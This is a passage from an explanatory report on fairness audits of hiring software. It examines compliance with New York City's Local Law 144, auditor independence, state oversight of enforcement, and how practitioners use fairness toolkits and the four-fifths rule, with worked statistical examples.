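Of the 391 employers, about 5% had published an audit and 3% a notice, and only 11 had published both. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, large internship providers, and employers already known to have posted audits. Including the known cases probably raised the count. The list also leaned towards professional jobs, so the results can't show what happens in shops or warehouses.

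Even when an audit existed, it was of little use to applicants. When the students failed to find one, they had typically clicked through 19 pages looking for it. Employers put the audits in page footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity reports. None of the published audits explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit proves little

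The study can't establish that most employers broke the law, because an employer may have no published audit for several reasons. It may use no hiring software at all. It may use covered software and have never tested it, or have tested it and hidden the result, both of which would be breaches. Or it may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its software. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's score, which outsiders can't see from its website.

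Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe cases where outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but can't tell how many of the others the law covers. Suppose five of 100 employers publish an audit. The compliance rate is 83% if six of the 100 use covered software, but 10% if 50 do.

When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an employer has an obvious interest in saying so, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Two others supplied an audit. The remaining employer said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, so the law changed that employer's behaviour without leading it to test the software.

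### What the published audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for audits of covered software and then decided not to publish them. Another employer took down an audit before the students' search began. That audit had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not explain the removal, and it may simply have stopped using the software.

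Hiding a bad result can make financial sense, because a lawsuit that uses the published figures may cost much more than the city's fine. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results, and their average is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

Gerchick and colleagues searched much more widely, until November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some of the audits came from vendors, which the law doesn't bind, so the total can't be compared with the 18 employers in the earlier study. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

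Missing data on sex and race is a more serious weakness because it affects even honest audits. In an invented example, 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the software selects 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The published ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. Another 100 men and 100 women leave the question blank, and the software selects 60 of those men and 10 of those women. The true rates are 52% for men and 38% for women, a ratio of 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, the ratios for many of the tools could be below 0.8. This shows how uncertain the published ratios are, but it doesn't establish that the tools' true ratios are below 0.8.

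Outsiders also struggle to follow a tool's audit results over time. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The city keeps no central collection, so Gerchick and colleagues had to archive the audits themselves.

### Who has the data and who pays the auditor

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The main practical difficulty was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually built the software and holds the records. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and some non-disclosure agreements kept data from the auditors. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for the audit.

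The law can thus lead employers to ask their vendors for a fairness test. Start-up founders and auditors in other interviews seldom described customers making such requests. Some vendors commissioned audits that no law required, presumably to help their sales. But an employer that depends on one vendor can't easily insist on a test.

Some clients were reluctant too. One auditor said that clients reacted to bad results as if going through the stages of grief, starting with the hope that they had sent the wrong data. Others had collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their software couldn't be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the national population. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, although the city's rules prohibit this.

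Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing what to test. The law lets an audit exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, provided the summary discloses the choice (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance hardly mentions sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

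The client usually pays for the audit, and two interviewees thought this could compromise an auditor's independence. The rules forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the client, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Many auditors already knew their clients. Some also offered advice on data and AI policy, and two said this earned them more than the audits. US law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but auditors of hiring software disagreed about whether giving advice made them less independent or helped them do a better job. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor.

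Some interviewees did see value in the audits. One said the audits had made clients think about responsible AI and given them a single document describing their system. Another called the law "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Auditors have a commercial interest in such laws, so their criticism is more credible than their praise.

### The State Comptroller checks the enforcer

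In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency's enforcement of the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had trouble identifying breaches, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The same problem stopped the Cornell researchers, but a regulator should be better able to demand answers from employers.

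The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same number of companies. The difference suggests that the agency missed signs of non-compliance that the auditors noticed. It doesn't show that more than half of the companies broke the law, because one company could account for several instances and the companies could still argue that the law didn't cover their software.

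The agency could not rely on complaints in place of inspections. It received two in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a business blog post. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers behaved well, since applicants often don't know that software scored them.

In the audit, the Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate counts 13 recommendations in the audit, and DCI Consulting reports that the agency promised to adopt most of them.

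### What changed in 2026

The agency has since become more assertive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. It also has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In the autumn, Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

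The analysts and technical staff could help establish how an employer uses a score, which is the hardest part of enforcing Local Law 144. But they have to divide their attention between hiring software, personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The city council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but the study doesn't require any employer to test its tools.

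There is no good evidence yet that published audits or penalties have increased. The count by Gerchick and colleagues ended more than a year before the Comptroller's report. Since early 2026, law firms and compliance companies have predicted tougher enforcement. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated tools they use for employment decisions, and such advice may itself prompt some testing.

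Repeating the Cornell search with the same 391 employers would be an easy way to look for a change. The result would be hard to interpret, because the number of audits could rise if more employers obeyed the law or if more used covered software. It could also fall if strict enforcement persuaded employers to stop using the software. Data on investigations and fines would help, especially if the agency also reported how many employers it had found were not covered by the law.

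### Symbolic compliance, or a badly enforced law?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s and later, which banned discrimination but left employers to work out what compliance meant. Many set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman argued that these structures could make an employer look lawful while hiring and promotion went on much as before, which researchers call symbolic compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman added that judges had come to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

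Parts of the New York record fit this account well. An employer can commission an audit, publish a ratio of 0.33, change nothing and still comply fully with Local Law 144. One employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Some news reports made the symbolism more convincing by wrongly describing the law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of bias.

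But the idea of symbolic compliance describes the few employers that published audits better than it describes New York employers as a whole. Most employers in the study had published neither an audit nor a notice, so they had not complied even symbolically. They were either breaking the law or not using software it covers. Even for the employers that published audits, there is little evidence on whether they changed their software after seeing the results.

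The main counter-argument is that the law failed because it was narrow and weakly enforced, and that this says little about legal demand as such. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on a draft of the rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Campaigners wanted to delete the condition that software must "substantially assist" a decision, because they expected employers to use it as a way out. It stayed in. (Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers, but the employers' later behaviour is consistent with the warning.)

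Other cases support the counter-argument. American lenders tested routinely while examiners checked them, and Meta met the numerical targets in its settlement. New York had no examiners, no targets and very few complaints. Such a law may produce few audits even if employers would respond strongly to a better one.

This explanation overlaps with Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, which included vague laws, an emphasis on procedure and weak enforcement. The two differ mainly over what would happen if the city enforced the law properly. If weak enforcement is the main cause, inspections and fines should lead to more testing and fairer software, whereas on Edelman's view employers might mostly produce better paperwork.

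The terms of the New York law give some reason to expect paperwork rather than fairer hiring tools. Strict enforcement would push more employers to publish audit results, but it couldn't make them fix a biased tool, because the law doesn't require it. Employers could also lawfully avoid the audit by reducing a score's weight from 40% to 33%, as in the earlier example, and still hire almost the same people.

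## Toolkit studies: what the software leaves out about law, deployment and the workplace

New York's auditors had trouble getting data and choosing which records to use, but the arithmetic was easy. Fairness toolkits automate the arithmetic. Most of the best-known toolkits are free, so a lack of software is unlikely to be the reason a company doesn't test.

### What the software needs before it can run

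Toolkits such as IBM's AIF360 and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, work on a table with one row per person. The columns contain the model's decision, the person's group and, if the test compares error rates, the correct answer, such as whether an applicant could do the job. The user picks a metric, and the software calculates it for each group and reports the difference or ratio. Many toolkits also offer methods for reducing a gap by changing the training data, the training method or the final decisions. AIF360 had more than 70 metrics and nine such methods, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

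A company has to settle several things before it can run the calculation, and the software can't settle them. Staff must decide which groups matter and which metric suits the decision. The company must hold data on those groups, which the law may restrict. One team needs the system's decisions and the group data in the same place, and a manager has to approve the time.

The correct answers needed to measure a model's errors are often missing too. In the hiring example, a toolkit can calculate the impact ratio of 0.82 from the selections alone. Comparing error rates also requires knowing which rejected applicants could have done the job, and employers rarely find that out.

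IBM does warn users about some of this. It recommends AIF360 only for problems such as allocating resources or assessing risk, and only where the protected characteristics are well defined.

### Tools for engineers with a free hand

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied the text and design of 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates in 2021. Technology companies produced 16 of them. Eleven were open-source code, and others were worksheets, checklists or card games for teams, so the sample includes more than fairness software.

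Most of the toolkits set out technical tasks for individual engineers and data scientists, even where their documentation also described fairness as a social problem. Many recommended consulting the people a system affects, but gave little advice on how to find them or what influence to give them. Deon, a checklist tool, was aimed at developers who "have influence over how data science gets done", but interviews suggest that many developers have much less influence than that.

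A set of cards from the design firm IDEO said that any team member should feel able to call for a pause. But an engineer who stops a launch may annoy the person who decides on promotions, and the cards did not explain how to deal with that. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources to help employees organise and gain more power at work.

The criticism by Wong and colleagues is reasonable where a toolkit's makers promise fairer systems and not just a calculation. It may be weaker for toolkits that promise only a calculation, since nobody expects a spreadsheet program to explain how to get a budget approved. Wong and colleagues also read the toolkits' materials but did not watch anyone use them, so a company could have supplied the missing authority itself. They recommend that toolkits help staff persuade their leaders to provide more time and resources.

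### What people do with a toolkit

Two studies from 2021 asked practitioners what they needed from toolkits. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits and used interviews and a survey to look for gaps. Brianna Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, who reviewed toolkit results prepared by the researchers. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners in both studies often didn't understand important differences between metrics. For example, they confused disparate impact with equal opportunity, which compares how often a model selects the qualified people in each group.

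Lee and Singh then joined Wesley Deng, who later led the 2026 review, for the 2022 study. It was the first in which researchers watched practitioners try to use toolkits on a task of their own. The eleven people who completed it had all faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school students should get extra tutoring, using data on about 650 students, and then tried Fairlearn and AIF360.

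Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and most of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such characteristics. None of those who did this considered whether other inputs might act as stand-ins for them. Removing the sex column can also make a fairness test impossible, because the software can't compare girls with boys without a record of their sex.

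The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because both toolkits supported that better. The switch can change who gets help. If a school can tutor 30 students and the model labels 80 "at risk", the label doesn't show which of the 80 need tutoring most. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

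Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or group would mean. They had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar programs, so some copying was inevitable. But several said they would do the same at work, where there is always a time limit. In the accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

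Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners and found that toolkits could both help and mislead. The ten with no practical experience of fairness methods first discussed how they would predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then had a tutorial on one toolkit, then worked on a similar problem about the use of medical services. They did not readily think about fairness in the first task, but in the second they discussed unfair outputs and weighed fairness metrics against accuracy.

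The study had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, so practice or the interviewer's questions may explain part of the change. One participant said the whole discussion had made more difference than the toolkit.

Twelve of the 30 participants relied on the toolkit uncritically, for example by declaring the model satisfactory once a metric reached a certain value. Six of the 12 were among the ten beginners, and two were among the 11 most experienced. This suggests that the people who most need guidance get the least from the software, although experienced users may have learned caution elsewhere. The choice between Fairlearn and AIF360 made no notable difference. Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other fields chose metrics more carefully than those who had learned about metrics mainly from code.

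### How a rule of thumb became a pass mark

Beginners will look for a threshold that tells them whether a model is acceptable, and many toolkits supply one. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) argue that computer scientists wrongly treated a rule that regulators used for screening as a legal test.

The rule dates to California guidance from 1972. By one account, some of those involved wanted a threshold of 70% and others 90%. They also wanted a statistical test, but the officials who would enforce the guidance could not be expected to carry one out. Federal agencies later needed a quick way to choose cases, because by 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies said in 1979 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

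In 2015, Michael Feldman and other computer scientists published a mathematical definition under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority group's is 0.8 or less. The federal guidelines divide by the highest selection rate of any group instead. If an employer selects 40% of a majority group and 60% of a minority, the guidelines give a ratio of 0.67, which suggests a problem for the majority, while the 2015 formula gives 1.5, which suggests none. The 2015 definition also left out the guidelines' exceptions and applied to any yes-or-no decision, not just employment.

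Toolkits then spread the 0.8 threshold. Watkins and Chen checked seven products in February 2022, and all except Fairlearn suggested it. The table covers the four open-source products.

| Toolkit | Downloads by February 2022 | Name for the ratio | Suggested 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 392,000 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AIF360 | 179,000 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 84,000 | Impact parity | Yes |
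| Audit-AI | 21,000 | 4/5 test | Yes |

The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, called a ratio above 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". AIF360 included a tutorial that applied the 0.8 threshold to data on medical spending, which has nothing to do with employment law. Fairlearn left the threshold out, but one data scientist who found none there took the 0.8 from AIF360 instead.

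Aequitas also applied the threshold to error rates, accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. This can produce odd results. A model that wrongly flags 1.0% of one group and 1.3% of another fails, because the ratio is 1.3. A model that wrongly flags 40% of one group and 49% of another passes with a ratio of about 1.23, although the gap is 30 times as large in percentage points.

American courts require much more than a ratio. Someone has to choose a suitable comparison group, and that choice is often contentious. For example, to judge whether a fire department in Brooklyn hires too few women, a lawyer might compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The claimant must also show that a particular practice caused the gap. In 2021 a federal court decided that an employer could not defeat a claim merely by satisfying the four-fifths rule. Fair lending regulations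 didn't mention the rule.

Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to prove the 2015 paper led toolkit makers to adopt the threshold, and that the paper used 0.8 only to simplify its notation. They also have no data on whether the threshold has harmed anyone, and newer versions of the toolkits may have changed it. But none of this affects their main point, which is that a ratio is a sensible first check, as the agencies used it, and that a good ratio shouldn't be treated as legal clearance. If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdraws the guidelines, toolkits may still use the threshold.

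### When the ratio misleads

The hiring model that selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 490 of 1,000 from group B has an impact ratio of 0.82, so it passes. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a tester can compare it with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Overall, the model selects 54.5% of applicants, so the calculation is:

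standard error = √(0.545 × 0.455 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022

The gap of 0.11 is about five standard errors, so the model almost certainly selects the two groups at different rates, even though it passes the four-fifths rule.

Suppose an employer selects three of five applicants from group A and two of five from group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, so the employer fails. But the standard error is 0.32, so the gap of 0.20 between the rates is only 0.6 standard errors. The software would flag this result even though five places can't be divided more evenly between two groups of five.

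The federal guidelines state that a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and that a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. For small employers, they suggest looking at a longer period. If the same employer repeated the three-to-two result in 12 rounds of hiring, it would have selected 36 of 60 people from group A and 24 of 60 from group B. The ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would now be 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

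A statistical significance test is also a poor way to decide whether a system passes. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50.0% and 49.8% differ by almost three standard errors, but few people would call that serious discrimination. Testers need to know both the size of a difference and its statistical significance, and someone has to judge the two together.

Watkins and Chen point out that the ratio also depends on which outcome the user enters as favourable. The hiring model rejects 40% of group A and 51% of group B. Dividing the smaller rejection rate by the larger gives 0.78, so the model fails the test, although it passes when the ratio is calculated from selection rates. Users can easily enter the wrong outcome when a model predicts something bad, such as fraud or default, because the software may treat a "yes" as the favourable result.

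### One model, many customers

A hiring-software vendor can run a competent test and still mislead a customer. In a hypothetical example, a vendor pools data from its two customers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain | 450 of 900 (50%) | 486 of 900 (54%) | 0.93 (lower for men) |
| Engineering firm | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 (lower for women) |
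| Both together | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 516 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.99 |

The vendor can honestly advertise a ratio of 0.99 while the engineering firm selects women half as often as men. This can happen even if the software is identical, because the firm's applicants may have different work histories or the firm may set a higher cutoff score. If the firm has contributed its own data, New York's rules would let it publish the 0.99 ratio.

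The firm can discover the problem without the vendor. It knows whom it selected, and if it has recorded applicants' sex, it can calculate the ratio in a spreadsheet. But it can't see which input caused the gap or try a different model. The vendor can do both, but it may not know the applicants' sex, the cutoff or whom the firm finally hired. A toolkit works only once somebody has combined the firm's records with the vendor's access to the model.

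Generative AI adds companies to the chain. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues notes that a company building a product on a general-purpose model may know little about how the developer designed the model. Even if both companies are willing to test for fairness, each may reasonably believe the other is better placed to do it.

A customer can partly address this by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to support a test on the customer's own applicants and to repeat it after each major update. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, but it could still ask for results broken down by type of employer, which would have exposed the gap in the example.

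### A cheaper test still needs someone to ask for it

The best argument for toolkits is that they make fairness testing less work once someone wants to do it. The 2026 review found that practitioners had little familiarity with toolkits before 2022, but that studies since 2023 describe people using and adapting them in daily work. Practitioners praised them because teams didn't have to write everything from scratch. Toolkits are also an easy way to learn. In the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, 32 of 39 respondents said they would likely explore one to learn about fairness concepts.

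A toolkit saves a larger share of the time a fairness test takes when demand has already removed other obstacles. Suppose a team needs 20 days to get permission and group data, five to choose groups and a metric, ten to write the code and five to explain the results. A toolkit that cuts the coding to one day reduces the total from 40 days to 31. If a customer has already demanded the test and supplied the data, the team skips the first 20 days, and the toolkit reduces the total from 20 days to 11.

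A quick test can also create demand for fairness testing. In workshops that Madaio and colleagues ran, managers wanted evidence of a disparity before they would pay for a test. An engineer who already has group data could produce a rough result in an afternoon and show it to them. Six of the 11 participants in the 2022 study liked a Fairlearn dashboard that charted results, and some thought it would help persuade leaders or other colleagues. The Fairlearn team later stopped developing the dashboard.

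The 2026 review cites a 2025 study in which practitioners still struggled to tell fairness metrics apart. The review also found that toolkits concentrate on a finished model's outputs and give little help with earlier decisions, such as which data to collect. Standard fairness libraries suit systems that sort people into categories, but lack most of what a team needs to test a chatbot's tone or advice.

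In the 2022 survey, 22 of the 24 people who answered a question about "stakeholder demand" said it was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, but it is limited. Seventy-one people had started the survey, and those who reached this question probably cared about fairness more than most. "Stakeholder" could also mean almost anyone, so the answers don't separate external demand from organisational pressure. One respondent mentioned concerns raised by superiors, while another wanted scorecards to show to customers and investors.

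Better tools could replace some of this demand if they ran automatically. In the experiments by Harrison and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, people rarely or never checked for bias unprompted, and software changed their behaviour. A company could build a similar check into the system that all its engineers use, so that the system's owner made one decision instead of separate teams making hundreds. But the owner would still have to make that decision, and someone would have to supply the group data. People can also easily ignore an automatic warning if nobody has to respond to it.

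The survey by Voria and colleagues suggests that making a toolkit more useful might increase its use among people who already know toolkits. But it doesn't help a team whose manager has refused to give them time to use one.

### Recording the law, the owner and the deadline

One respondent to the 2022 survey complained that most ready-made techniques ignore the "regulatory landscape, and real-world deployment". Deng and colleagues suggested that a toolkit's documentation could indicate how the toolkit relates to particular laws, which might prompt engineers to talk to their legal colleagues. Some newer projects start from the law. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), for instance, concerns a toolkit for the EU's AI Act. The 2026 review also describes a template for assessing an AI system's impact. Researchers designed it with developers and compliance specialists, who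 praised it for fitting both the AI Act and their existing work.

Before calculating anything, a fairness toolkit could also require users to enter where the company will use the model and under which laws, who must decide what to do about the result, and by what date. For the hiring model, it could then report the ratio of 0.82 with the five standard errors, and warn that a ratio above 0.8 is no defence in an American court. It would send the result to the named person and remind them if they had not recorded a decision by the deadline. For the employer with ten applicants, it would report that the sample was too small and suggest combining a year's hiring data.

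This would mainly change what happens after the test. At present an engineer can find a gap, mention it in a meeting and hear no more about it. With a named owner and a date, there would be a record of any inaction that a director, customer or auditor could ask to see. The record would also help a successor after a reorganisation. Even unanswered, the three questions might be useful, because a blank space for the owner would show that no one had taken responsibility.

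The tool would also have drawbacks. Legal information goes out of date quickly, as American lenders found in July 2026, so somebody would have to maintain it for every place where the company operates. A wrong legal note could mislead people, as the 0.8 threshold has, and do more harm than no note. Lawyers might object to software that automatically records a disparity and the name of the person who did nothing about it. Some companies would respond by testing less or by running tests outside the tool.

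The software also could not check whether the named owner had any power. A product manager under pressure to launch could complete the form by entering a junior analyst's name and a date after the launch. A company could prevent this by refusing to release a model until someone with authority over the launch had signed the decision, but managers would have to make and enforce that rule. None of these studies tested such a tool, so it is unknown whether using one would lead to more repairs or if people would just fill in the forms.
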